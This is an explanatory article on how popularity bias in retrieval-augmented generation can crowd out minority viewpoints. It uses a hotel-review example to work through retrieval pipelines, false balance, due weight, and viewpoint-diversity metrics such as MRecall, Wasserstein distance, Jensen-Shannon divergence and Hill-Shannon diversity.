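# Popularity bias in retrieval-augmented generation and the representation of minority viewpoints

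## What retrieval-augmented generation is, and where popularity enters it

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by searching a collection of documents and passing a few of them to a language model, which writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Language models already held many facts from training, known as parametric knowledge, but developers could not easily correct those facts or show where an answer came from. A searchable collection helps with both problems because its owner can add or remove documents and the answer can cite them. Commercial chatbots now have search modes that use RAG, and AI search services use it to answer queries in prose with citations to web pages.

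RAG systems may leave out minority views, because search and recommendation rankings often favour what is already popular and a RAG system uses only the first few documents in the ranking. Readers of an ordinary results page can keep scrolling and see that people disagree, but a single written answer may give them no sign of it.

### One question through the pipeline

*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain of noise. Suppose the hotel has 1,000 reviews, and a RAG system uses five of them to answer a traveller who asks what guests think.

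Someone first has to build the collection. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Hotel reviews are short enough to leave whole. A collection of reviews leaves out the views of guests who never wrote one, and no later step adds them.

The retriever is the component that scores all the documents against the query and returns the best matches. The older kind matches words: BM25, the standard formula, gives a review points for each query word it contains, and more for a rare word than for a common one. The newer kind compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between a query q and a document d is cosine similarity:

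cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the lists' lengths as vectors, so the result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lewis and colleagues skipped the division and used q · d alone. Hybrid systems run a word matcher and an embedding retriever side by side.

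A reranker then reorders the retriever's candidates. It is slower because it processes the query and the candidates together instead of comparing embeddings from a ready-made index, so it handles only a shortlist. One example of current practice is the reference pipeline in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations at the US standards institute NIST. In this pipeline, a word-based retriever and an embedding retriever each return 1,000 passages, a formula merges the two lists by rank, a reranker built on a large language model reorders the top 1,000, and the best 100 go on to the next stage.

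Those 100 are the top-k, the only documents the language model gets. For the hotel, k is 5. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the field, writes the probability of an answer y to a query x as a sum over the top-k documents:

P(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, d₁) · P(d₁ | x) + … + P(y | x, dₖ) · P(dₖ | x)

In each term, P(d | x) is the document's relevance score as a probability, and P(y | x, d) is the probability that the model writes y when given that document. The exact sum would run over the whole collection. Stopping at k gives every other document a weight of zero, so the review in sixth place has no more influence than the one in thousandth place. Many systems skip the sum and paste all k documents into the model's prompt, which also leaves out the sixth review.

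Citations come last. TREC entrants write at most 400 words and link their sentences to supporting passages, and the evaluation checks each sentence against the passage it cites. If the hotel answer came from five glowing reviews, every sentence would pass. As Thakur and colleagues point out, each claim would trace to a real review, but the traveller still wouldn't learn that two in five guests had a bad time. Detecting such omissions requires a separate check.

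### What the cut does to the 40%

Some of the loss would occur even without bias. If the five reviews were drawn at random, they would include two complaints on average, but about 8% of draws (0.6⁵) would include none. A view that only 10% of reviewers express would be absent from 59% of draws.

Even a small difference in average scores can sharply reduce the complaints' share of the top five, because the top five of 1,000 come from the extreme end of the ranking. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, and the satisfied reviews score half a standard deviation higher on average. Complaints then take about 13% of the top five places instead of 40%, and roughly half the time they take none.

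Thakur and colleagues say that similarity scoring produces such a tilt by favouring the dominant cluster of reviews. That does not follow from the formula, because cosine similarity compares one review with one query and takes no account of how many other reviews are like it. In a position paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team at Amazon, point out that documents with opposed views may use similar vocabulary and land close together in embedding space. A retriever that could not distinguish the two sides for this reason would give the majority its 60% on average, not more. Any tilt would have to come from something else, possibly the retriever's training or the wording of the query, since a request for "a lovely hotel" resembles praise more than complaint.

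### Four things called popularity

The word covers at least four quantities, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the rest.

| Sense of "popularity" | In the hotel case | Can a ranker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Past attention to a document | Clicks and "helpful" votes on a review | Yes, if the operator records it |
| Fame of a website | The review is on a big travel site, not a personal blog | Yes, for instance through links to the site |
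| Fame of a topic | The hotel is a landmark, not a roadside motel | Partly, through query logs and the text the retriever learned from |
| Share of documents that express a view | 600 of 1,000 reviews are favourable | Not by scoring documents one at a time |

Data on past attention, such as clicks, links or citation counts, are popularity signals when they are used in ranking or training. According to Google's guide for website owners, its generative features use RAG and rely on "our core Search ranking systems" to find pages, so any popularity signal that shapes ordinary results also affects the AI answer. A plain embedding retriever can work without click data. The one that Lewis and colleagues used had none and was trained on questions paired with passages that contain the answers.

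Popularity can still enter through the language model inside the retriever. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight embedding retrievers on pairs of template sentences. The sentences in each pair stated the same relation about the same subject and differed only in the answer, so they fitted the query equally well. The researchers also measured how much more likely each retriever's underlying model rated one answer than the other. All eight retrievers tended to favour the sentence with the more likely answer, and this bias increased with the difference in likelihood (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). A weaker correlation (0.13 to 0.30) remained when the sentence with the more likely answer stated the wrong relation. The bias also appeared on questions with several valid answers, which are the closest these tests come to differences of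 viewpoint. The researchers worry that a search for treatments of a disease could favour the best-known one.

That explains how the effect can happen, but not how often it does. The main tests used short factual sentences instead of arguments, and included only cases where the model already preferred the standard answer. They also measured what the model expected rather than how well known an answer was, though a model presumably expects the answers that appear often in its training text.

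Retrieval can also be skewed by factors unrelated to popularity. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews findings that embedding retrievers are sensitive to a passage's length, the position of matching terms and formal style. If satisfied guests write tidy paragraphs and those who slept badly write short, angry notes, the complaints could rank lower however many people agree with them.

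The share of documents that express a view matters most for minority viewpoints, but it is the hardest of the four for a ranker to use. A noise complaint gets the same cosine score whether 4 or 400 other guests agree. Thakur and colleagues had to use a language model to label every document's sentiment before they could count how many expressed each view.

### What counts as a minority viewpoint

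A minority viewpoint is a position that fewer people hold, or fewer documents express, than a rival position. These two measures can differ. If annoyed guests are more likely to write reviews, noise complaints might make up 40% of the reviews but come from 15% of the guests. Anyone who wants an answer to reflect "what guests think" has to decide which percentage to use, and a system that has only the reviews cannot work out the percentage of guests.

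The viewpoint of a minority group is different from a viewpoint that few people hold. Members of an ethnic or religious minority disagree among themselves, and on many questions most of them agree with the majority. Retrieved posts can even cover a wider range of opinions but a narrower range of people. When Agrawal and colleagues added opinion labels to an index of posts from an online sellers' forum, the spread of sentiment among the retrieved posts rose by 27%, but coverage of the sellers' size categories, one of the paper's stand-ins for demographics, fell from 78% to 68%.

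False claims also need separating out. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sort disagreements among search results by how a good answer should handle them. If opinions or research findings are opposed, the answer should summarize the sides neutrally. If a figure is outdated, the answer should use the newer one, and it should not rely on a source that contains misinformation. They count sources as opposed only if one person could not reasonably agree with all of them at once. By that test, "quiet rooms" and "noisy rooms" conflict, but "friendly staff" and "thin walls" do not.

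Annotators on that project found 115 cases of conflicting opinions or findings in search results for 458 queries, and 5 cases of misinformation. This ratio can't be taken as an estimate for the whole web, because the researchers drew the queries from datasets with many conflicts and search engines demote misleading pages. It does suggest that most disagreements in search results can't be resolved by removing false claims. Rare claims whose truth is disputed are harder to handle, because calling them "misinformation" means taking a side in the dispute.

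### Where the concern comes from

*The Matthew Effect in Science*, published by the sociologist Robert K. Merton in 1968, is the classic statement of the idea that attention goes to those who already have it. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her that eminent scientists get too much credit for joint or simultaneous discoveries and unknown scientists get too little. He named the pattern after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more, and extended it from credit to reading. Scientists cannot keep up with their literature, so they look for cues about what to read. In one study of psychologists, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23% of their choices. Merton thought this was partly useful because a known name gets new work noticed quickly, but it hurt scientists like Gregor Mendel, whose papers on heredity met with so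 little response that he refused to publish his further results.

Computer scientists found a similar pattern in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, and the term popularity bias became established there. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*. The earliest, from 2008, dealt with little-known items without using the phrase, and interest grew sharply around 2018. Popularity in this literature usually means a count of ratings, clicks or purchases. Researchers worry about a feedback loop in which people buy what the system recommends and the system then learns from those purchases. At one North American retailer, a recommender raised sales of niche items but raised sales of popular ones even more. Some researchers call any emphasis on popular items a bias and others only an exaggerated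 one, while Klimashevskaia and colleagues would count only emphasis that limits the system's value or does harm. *Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, another review, gives a reason for such caution when it acknowledges that items can become popular because they are good. In search, the natural standard is relevance to the query, so popularity bias in a ranking is a tendency to favour already popular items more than their relevance warrants.

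### The chain of claims

The argument that popularity bias pushes minority views out of AI answers depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Rankers favour popular documents beyond their relevance. This is plausible for a ranker that uses clicks or links. For a plain embedding retriever it depends on subtler routes like the one Avigad and colleagues found.
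2. Popular documents carry majority views. They may not. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that controversial material, fake news included, often draws heavy engagement on social media, so a popularity signal could just as well lift a fringe position.
3. The set of documents that reaches the model is therefore skewed. AI search has a feature that might work against this, query fan-out, in which the model sends off several related searches at once. According to an earlier page from Google, fan-out lets it show "a wider and more diverse set of helpful links" than classic search. More links from more sites could still all agree with one another.
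4. The written answer inherits the skew. Agrawal and colleagues hold that a model can reason only over what it receives, which is too strong. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% of questions right on one test set. Parametric knowledge might supply the missing side of a famous debate. It is unlikely to know about one hotel's walls.
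5. Readers are affected. For that, the traveller has to come away thinking better of the hotel than an ordinary page of reviews would have left them thinking, or book a room they would otherwise have passed over.

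## How viewpoint diversity is measured, and how much room a minority view is owed

Suppose the RAG system in the hotel example picks four glowing reviews and one complaint about noise. Whether that choice underrepresents the unhappy 40% depends on how much space they deserved. One complaint is enough if every view only has to appear, but there should be two if the five reviews should reflect the proportions among all reviewers. If the traveller wants to know how loud the rooms are, one guest with a sound meter may deserve more space than everyone else together. The same five reviews can meet one standard and fail another, so a finding that a system "loses minority views" means little without knowing which standard the researchers applied.

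### Three targets

The simplest target is viewpoint coverage, which requires each distinct position to appear somewhere. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a careful version called Overton pluralism, after the political scientists' term for the range of ideas a public finds acceptable. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The window W(x) for a query x is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic response presents all of them and no others.

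Coverage makes most sense when the reader has a decision to make. A light sleeper choosing a hotel needs to know that some guests found it noisy, and whether they were 15% or 40% matters less. The quality of an argument doesn't depend on how many people make it, and a system that gives only one of several reasonable answers may have picked it arbitrarily or with a bias. Coverage also requires the least information, since it needs a list of positions but no data on who holds them.

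In *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) grade documents on seven steps from "strongly opposing" to "strongly supporting", and their ideal list gives each step a seventh of the places. The list also includes a spread of reasons for each stance, because one person may support school uniforms to improve grades and another because students like them. They justify this standard by appeal to deliberative democracy, in which both sides of a debate should be heard regardless of how many people support each. They tested it on atheism, school uniforms and intellectual property, which they chose because science cannot settle them. The standard would work poorly for hotel reviews, because a hotel that 95% of guests loved would look as divisive as one that half of them hated.

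Proportional representation gives each position the share it has in a stated population. Sorensen and colleagues call the matching property of a language model distributional pluralism, which means the model is as likely to give an answer as the reference population is. If the traveller asks what guests think, the answer is the 60/40 split, and presenting opinion as evenly divided would be as wrong as hiding the split. Proportion also offers some protection against fringe views. Agrawal and colleagues, the Amazon team that wrote the position paper on opinions in RAG, respond to the objection that they would amplify such views by saying they want representation "proportional to prevalence". Coverage and proportion are both still used as goals for language models, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists both.

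Choosing the population to represent is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues ask whom a general chatbot should represent, and point out that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how people would answer. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the population target from the documents, but acknowledge that this may fail if the collection is a biased sample. Thakur and colleagues leave the choice to the operator, who can use the documents, star ratings or a survey. Representing opinions proportionally also includes harmful ones whenever they are common, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest doing it only within a window of reasonable answers.

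The third target is to weight views by the evidence for them. People often ask questions to learn what is true, and the number of people who hold a view is at best an indirect clue to that. A parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe wants to know what the trials found, and a summary that represented each opinion in proportion to its popularity would serve them poorly. But someone has to judge the evidence, and a search company that did so would be judging it for millions of people, including on questions where experts disagree.

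### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the right target depends on the kind of question. They write θ for the thing a query asks about and D for the collection of documents. A factual query has one true state θ\*, and as the collection grows, the system's beliefs should shrink to that point:

P(θ | D) → δ(θ − θ\*)

For an opinion query, more documents should leave the spread in place, and the beliefs should settle on the population's distribution:

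P(θ | D) → P_pop(θ)

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from real variation, such as differences of opinion, aleatoric. Retrieval should therefore reduce entropy (how spread out a distribution is) for factual questions but preserve it for opinion questions.

The second formula holds only if the documents are a fair sample of the people. Making a skewed collection larger does not correct it.

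The two kinds of question are also more alike than the formulas imply. "What do guests think of the noise?" has a correct answer, for instance that 40% complain, and more data helps a system estimate it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that opinion queries carry epistemic uncertainty about the distribution itself. "Is this a good hotel?" is different, because a traveller who knew every guest's opinion would still have to decide. Representing views in proportion suits questions about what people think, covering the range of views suits decisions, and weighting by evidence suits factual questions such as "How loud is the street at night?" A traveller might type "hotel noise" to ask any of these questions.

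A factual query can also retrieve a mix of facts and opinions. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a seller who asks a forum's search system, "What are the shipping rates for small parcels?" The results may include both the official rate schedule and other sellers' complaints about rate increases. Because both are about shipping rates, a retriever that compares embeddings can't determine which is authoritative.

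Most tests of RAG leave out opinion questions. Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 36 evaluation datasets from 2013 to 2025 and found only one, OpinioRAG, that tests how well a system summarizes opinions. They gave partial credit to three others: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods; PIR, which tests whether retrievers can follow a requested perspective; and BERDS, from Chen and Choi's *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024). They gave the other 32 no credit. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, the 32 include the conflict dataset of Cattan and colleagues, who ask for a neutral summary when opinions are opposed. But even if several classifications were changed, a large majority of the benchmarks would still measure whether a system finds the right answer, without detecting missing opinions.

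### False balance and due weight

The most serious objection to making room for minority views, which comes from science journalism, is that it can create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines this as presenting opposed viewpoints as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It arises when reporters extend the habit of hearing both sides from opinions, where it works well, to facts.

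Climate change is the standard case of false balance. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) analysed coverage from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and concluded that the norm of balanced reporting had helped to move public discussion of global warming away from what scientists were saying. Grimes (2019), in *A dangerous balancing act*, compares the support for climate denial to the support for phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, and complains that the press gave denial roughly equal coverage. In an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, falsely balanced articles lowered people's estimates of how far climate scientists agree, but warning them about the technique beforehand cancelled the effect.

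False balance in newspaper coverage of climate change has since become much less common. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined a random sample of 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) attributed it mainly to humans, 150 (6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 (4%) denied or played down the human role. They updated the 2004 study partly because other researchers kept citing it as evidence about current coverage. False balance still occurs on newer topics. According to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, reports in September 2025 presented the US president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

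Language models may be less prone to false balance than one might fear. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a test of three open models on subjects with a scientific consensus. The models did not shift towards false balance when the user's wording expressed doubt, but a RAG system could face a harder test if two or three of its five retrieved documents contradict the consensus.

Wikipedia's long-standing rule of due weight is meant to prevent false balance. Articles should cover the significant views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not among editors or the general public. Views held by tiny minorities generally appear only in articles about those views, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss whether it is flat. In effect, this is proportional representation of reliable publications rather than people.

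A RAG system could do something similar by taking its population target from experts. McAllister and colleagues cite research finding that 97% of the relevant scientists agree that humans contribute to climate change. If the system retrieves five documents, it comes closest to a 97/3 split when all five accept the consensus. A coverage rule that listed denial as one of the views would require at least one of the five documents to represent it, nearly seven times its share among the scientists.

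Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a badly drawn window of reasonable answers could produce false balance. Their own definition carries this risk because it counts an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population agree with it. In a country where a quarter of adults rejected human-caused warming, that view would fall inside the window even though the evidence contradicts it. The definition gives no rule for choosing between popular support and evidence, but it allows "top-down restrictions", which leaves the choice to whoever runs the system.

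The objection is weaker for questions without a settled answer, which arise even in climate coverage. The Boykoffs also studied coverage of how to respond to warming. ScienceBlog reported that they found 78% of articles "balanced" between courses of action ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory, and they treated this as a failing similar to false balance about the causes. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts their finding about the science, objects that the paper conflates what the science says with what ought to be done. That criticism seems right. Scientists can establish how a tonne of carbon dioxide affects the climate, but the choice between a tax and a voluntary scheme also depends on what people value, so a reporter who presents both sides of that choice isn't misleading readers.

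Another reply is that popularity is a poor stand-in for evidence. A 2020 study that McAllister and colleagues cite found that press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage in three US newspapers as those calling for it. Repetition also makes claims more persuasive (*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*). A count of documents therefore partly measures publicity and copying. This reply weakens the case for proportional representation more than the case for evidence weighting, at least when the population target comes from the documents.

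Due weight also runs into some trouble because it depends on prominence in reliable sources, which is still a kind of popularity. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should leave out the view of an extremely small minority even if they can prove it true. An encyclopedia that followed this rule in the 1870s would have left out Mendel's laws of heredity. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, objects to the policy for a different reason. In his draft of January 2002, he told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without implying that any of them was correct, and he did not mention proportion. His wording encourages false balance on the shape of the Earth, which the present rule prevents, but it seems better than counting publications for a dispute about school uniforms.

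Including a minority view and stating how much support it has would soften the conflict. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this, while noting that language models were not yet good at it. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* praises a news article in *Nature* for a similar approach, in which several independent experts explained that causal evidence was lacking. If an answer about a hotel included the fact that about two in five reviewers complain of noise, it would hardly matter whether one or two of the five retrieved reviews were complaints. But the model cannot work out that proportion from five reviews, so someone would have to count the views in the whole collection and give the model the figure.

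### Labels come first

Counting viewpoints requires labels, and people disagree about them. For BERDS, Chen and Choi labelled 542 passage-perspective pairs by hand, marking whether each passage contained the perspective. On the 176 pairs they used to check agreement, Cohen's kappa was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then built an automatic judge to approximate the human labels, so any BERDS score reflects errors in both the labels and the judge.

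Agrawal et al. had a language model extract opinions from forum posts and asked three colleagues to check 129 of them. The annotators agreed 80.6% of the time. Their agreement was poor by one standard statistic, Fleiss' kappa (0.23), but excellent by another, Gwet's AC1 (0.845). The two differ because 91% of the annotators' votes were positive, which makes chance agreement likely and kappa hard to interpret. The team reasonably prefers AC1, but because nearly every vote was positive, the check gives little evidence of how reliable the labels would be on difficult posts.

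Some documents don't fit a single label. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) mentions debate forums, where one page may hold every available view. The paper's "neutral" label covers a balanced overview, a page with no opinion and an off-topic page, although only the overview would help a reader see both sides.

The number of labels also changes the result. Five hotel reviews, one of which complains about street noise, cover both views if the labels are "satisfied" and "noisy". If the labels separate street noise from thin walls, the same reviews cover only two of three views. BERDS has an average of 2.3 perspectives per question, usually one for and one against, and Chen and Choi used GPT-4 to write many of them. On questions with only two perspectives, a retriever can get a perfect score without finding a third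 position.

### MRecall: does every view appear?

Chen and Choi measure coverage with MRecall at k, which they adapted from work on factual questions with several right answers. Let m be the number of views on a question and k the number of retrieved documents. Then:

MRecall@k = 1 if the k documents contain at least min(m, k) of the m views, and 0 otherwise

A set of k retrieved documents passes if it contains every view on the question, or k of the views when there are more than k. For example, five documents on a question with seven views must contain five of those views. The retriever's score is the percentage of questions on which its set passes.

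MRecall gives no partial credit, so a set of retrieved documents that contains four of five views scores zero, as does a set that contains only one. It also doesn't measure how much room each view gets. Four glowing reviews and one complaint score the same as three glowing reviews and two complaints, even if the one complaint is a single sentence in the last document.

Chen and Choi also report precision, the share of retrieved documents that contain at least one of the listed views. Precision measures relevance but not balance, so five positive reviews would have a precision of 100% and an MRecall of 0.

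### Fairness down a ranking

MRecall treats the top-k documents as an unordered set. On an ordinary results page order matters, because people pay less attention to lower results. Draws and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, borrowed measures that other researchers had developed to check whether rankings treat groups of people fairly, and applied them to viewpoints. All their measures follow one template:

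nRB = (1/Z) · Σᵢ F(i) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to N

F(i) is the amount of bias in the first i results of a list of N. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) makes the top of the list count more: the weight is 1 at the first result, 0.5 at the third and about 0.29 at the tenth. Z rescales the total so that the most unfair possible order of the same documents scores 1. The measure they recommend most widely, normalized discounted difference, uses

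F(i) = | (minority documents in the first i) / i − (minority documents in all N) / N |

Suppose a list of five hotel reviews has a single complaint, in last place. Complaints are 20% of the list but 0% of its first one, two, three and four results. The four differences of 0.2, discounted and added up, come to 0.51. The most unfair order puts the complaint first, which gives 1.08, so the list scores 0.51 / 1.08, or about 0.48. If a fifth glowing review replaces the complaint, the minority's share is zero both overall and at every depth, so every difference is zero and the measure detects no bias.

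The measure has this blind spot because it compares the ranking with its own contents. This does little harm if N is the thousand candidates a retriever returns, but it makes the measure useless for checking only the five documents a language model receives.

The example shows another weakness, since a complaint scores twice as badly in first place as in last place. Draws and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with 700 labelled items. They varied how strongly a ranking favoured one side and generated 1,000 rankings at each setting. With the strongest bias towards the minority, the score was 1. With the strongest bias against it, the average score was about 0.85 when the minority made up 43% of the list and about 0.55 when it made up 26%. The measures are therefore least sensitive when a small minority is ranked too low, which is the case people worry about in AI search.

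Their 2023 measure uses a different standard of comparison. At each depth of the list, it checks for a neutral average stance, equal shares for the seven stances and a spread of reasons, then takes a weighted average of the three results. A list with no complaints now scores badly, as it should. However, five documents cannot cover all seven stances, so even the best possible set of five would show some bias.

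The logarithmic discount reduces a document's weight gradually with rank, which models a person reading down a page. In RAG, the important drop comes after rank k, because lower-ranked documents are not passed to the language model, but the discount has no step there.

### Distance from a population target

When the target is proportional representation, the natural measure is the distance between two distributions: the opinions in the retrieved documents and the opinions in the population. Thakur and colleagues, whose reranking method WARP tries to reduce this distance, label each document on a scale of seven steps, −30, −20, −10, 0, +10, +20 and +30, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They use the Wasserstein-1 distance:

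W₁(P, Q) = Σᵢ | CDF_P(sᵢ) − CDF_Q(sᵢ) | · Δs

CDF_P(sᵢ) is the share of P at step sᵢ or below, Δs is the gap between steps (here 10), and the sum runs over every step except the last. If each distribution is a row of sand piles, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels.

Suppose 60% of opinion about the hotel is at +20 and 40% is at −20, and the system retrieves five documents, all at +20. Both running totals are zero up to −30. At −20, −10, 0 and +10, the population's total is 0.4 and the documents' total is still 0. Both reach 1 at +20. Multiplying each of the four gaps of 0.4 by the 10-point spacing and adding the results gives a distance of 16. The sand-pile version is quicker, since 40% of the sand has to move 40 points and 0.4 × 40 = 16. With four documents at +20 and one at −20, only 20% of the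 sand has to move, so the distance is 8. With three at +20 and two at −20, the distance is 0.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the usual alternative. It compares each distribution with R, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R), where KL(P‖R) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / R(x))

The Jensen-Shannon measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Agrawal and colleagues reject it partly because they say it isn't well defined when there is no overlap. That objection applies instead to KL divergence computed directly between the two distributions, which can be infinite.

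Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of opinions, which is its main defect when opinions are ordered. Suppose the system retrieves three documents at +20 as before, but the two that should be at −20 are at +10, so unhappy guests seem mildly pleased. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 30 = 12. If the two documents are at −10 instead, so that they are still complaints but milder ones, the distance is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.4 in both cases, because it reflects only the 40% of opinion in the wrong category.

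| Five retrieved documents | Wasserstein-1 | Jensen-Shannon | MRecall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| three at +20, two at −20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| four at +20, one at −20 | 8 | 0.03 | 1 |
| five at +20 | 16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| three at +20, two at −10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 |
| three at +20, two at +10 | 12 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the MRecall column, everything above zero counts as one view and everything below zero as the other. The third and fourth rows show an odd result: by Jensen-Shannon, dropping every complaint (0.24) is a smaller error than making the complaints one step milder (0.40). By Wasserstein-1, dropping them is the larger error (16 versus 4), and most travellers would probably agree with that ranking.

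Wasserstein-1 requires views that can be ordered along a line. Some questions in BERDS, such as which alternative to Twitter is best, have answers in no particular order, so Jensen-Shannon is a better choice for them. Wasserstein-1 also treats every step on the scale as equally large, though the gap between a mild complaint and indifference may matter more than the gap between praise and high praise. On a sentiment scale, different views can also get the same score. A complaint about noise and a complaint about bedbugs can both be at −20, so a set that replaces the first with the second still scores a perfect 0.

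Proportion and coverage conflict when a minority is small. Suppose there are two views and five documents, and a share p of the population holds the minority view. Leaving that view out misplaces a share p, while giving it one document misplaces |0.2 − p|. Leaving it out therefore gives the smaller Wasserstein distance whenever p is below 10%, or below 1/(2k) for k documents. Retrieving 20 documents lowers the threshold to 2.5%. With five documents, a system that minimized the distance would never include a 9% view, whereas a random draw would include it more than a third of the time.

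Agrawal and colleagues want the distance to cover more than retrieval. Their full objective is

L = W₂(P_pop, P_docs) + α · W₂(P_pop, P_reader) + β · max Δ_g

W₂ is similar to W₁ but penalizes long moves more heavily. The first term compares the population with the retrieved documents, the second compares the population with the opinions a reader would infer from the written answer, and the third covers the demographic group whose opinions fare worst. The second term comes closest to what matters to the traveller, but the team did not measure it. They asked annotators which of two answers better reflected a range of opinions, which does not test whether readers would infer the right percentages.

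### Concentration and variety

Some studies have no population target and ask only how concentrated or varied the results are. For concentration the usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If site i receives xᵢ citations, there are n sites, and x̄ is the average number of citations per site:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

The double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of sites. G is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single site out of many gets them all. Suppose an AI search service gives 100 citations, 55 to one site and 5 each to nine others. The Gini coefficient is 0.45. Counting ten more sites that were available but got no citations raises it to 0.73, although the service behaved the same way. Two Gini figures are comparable only if the researchers drew up their lists of sites in the same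 way.

The coefficient also doesn't measure the diversity of views, because ten equally cited sites may all carry the same news agency story and one heavily cited forum may contain every side of the argument.

For variety, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists developed to measure the diversity of species. They have a language model break answers into separate claims, group claims that mean the same thing, and work out the share pᵢ of each group. Then:

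D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The negated sum is entropy, and its exponential, D, is the effective number of claims. If K claims are equally common, D is exactly K. Two claims split 60/40 give 1.96, an 80/20 split gives 1.65, and a single claim gives 1. Wright and colleagues prefer D to a plain count of distinct claims, which gives a claim made once the same weight as one made a thousand times. They also prefer it to raw entropy, whose logarithmic scale makes it hard to say that one system is twice as diverse as another.

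The score depends heavily on how many answers the researchers collect. A system with a narrow repertoire soon runs out of new claims, while a varied one keeps producing rare ones, so stopping both at the same number of claims understates the difference between them. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate how much of each system's repertoire they have seen, using the number of claims that turned up only once (f₁) or twice (f₂) in a sample of n:

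coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

If many claims appear only once, more probably remain unseen. The researchers then thin out the samples until all have the same estimated coverage before comparing them. "Coverage" here is a statistical term for how complete the sampling is. It does not measure whether each viewpoint appears.

Grouping claims also introduces error. When Wright and colleagues used a language model to check their groups, it classified about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked as belonging in a group. Each missed match causes one claim to be counted as two, which raises the diversity score.

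Hill-Shannon diversity does not depend on which claims are common. If the hotel answers switched from 60% praise and 40% complaints to the reverse, D would stay at 1.96. It also does not depend on whether claims are true, so a system that started occasionally claiming that the Earth is flat would score slightly higher.

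## How rankers learn from clicks, links and citations: models and simulations

A ranking can favour popular documents only if the system has some information about popularity. A search engine may have click logs or a map of links, a scholarly database has citation counts, and an embedding retriever has the text pairs it was trained on. People then click on or cite what ranks high, which strengthens the signal. Researchers have modelled this loop for more than twenty years, with conflicting results about whether it makes less popular viewpoints hard to find.

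### Clicks and links in Google's ranking

Outsiders know some details of Google's ranking because the US government sued the company for monopolising search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) summarised the testimony in its ruling on remedies. A system called Navboost keeps a table of the results people clicked for each query. The table covers 13 months of searches worldwide, which Bing would need more than 17 years to match. Google also has a separate popularity signal. Two exhibits suggest that it uses visits made in Chrome and the number of links to a page, but nobody testified about it. Popularity also helps determine how often Google's crawler revisits a page, so it affects the collection of pages as well as their ranking.

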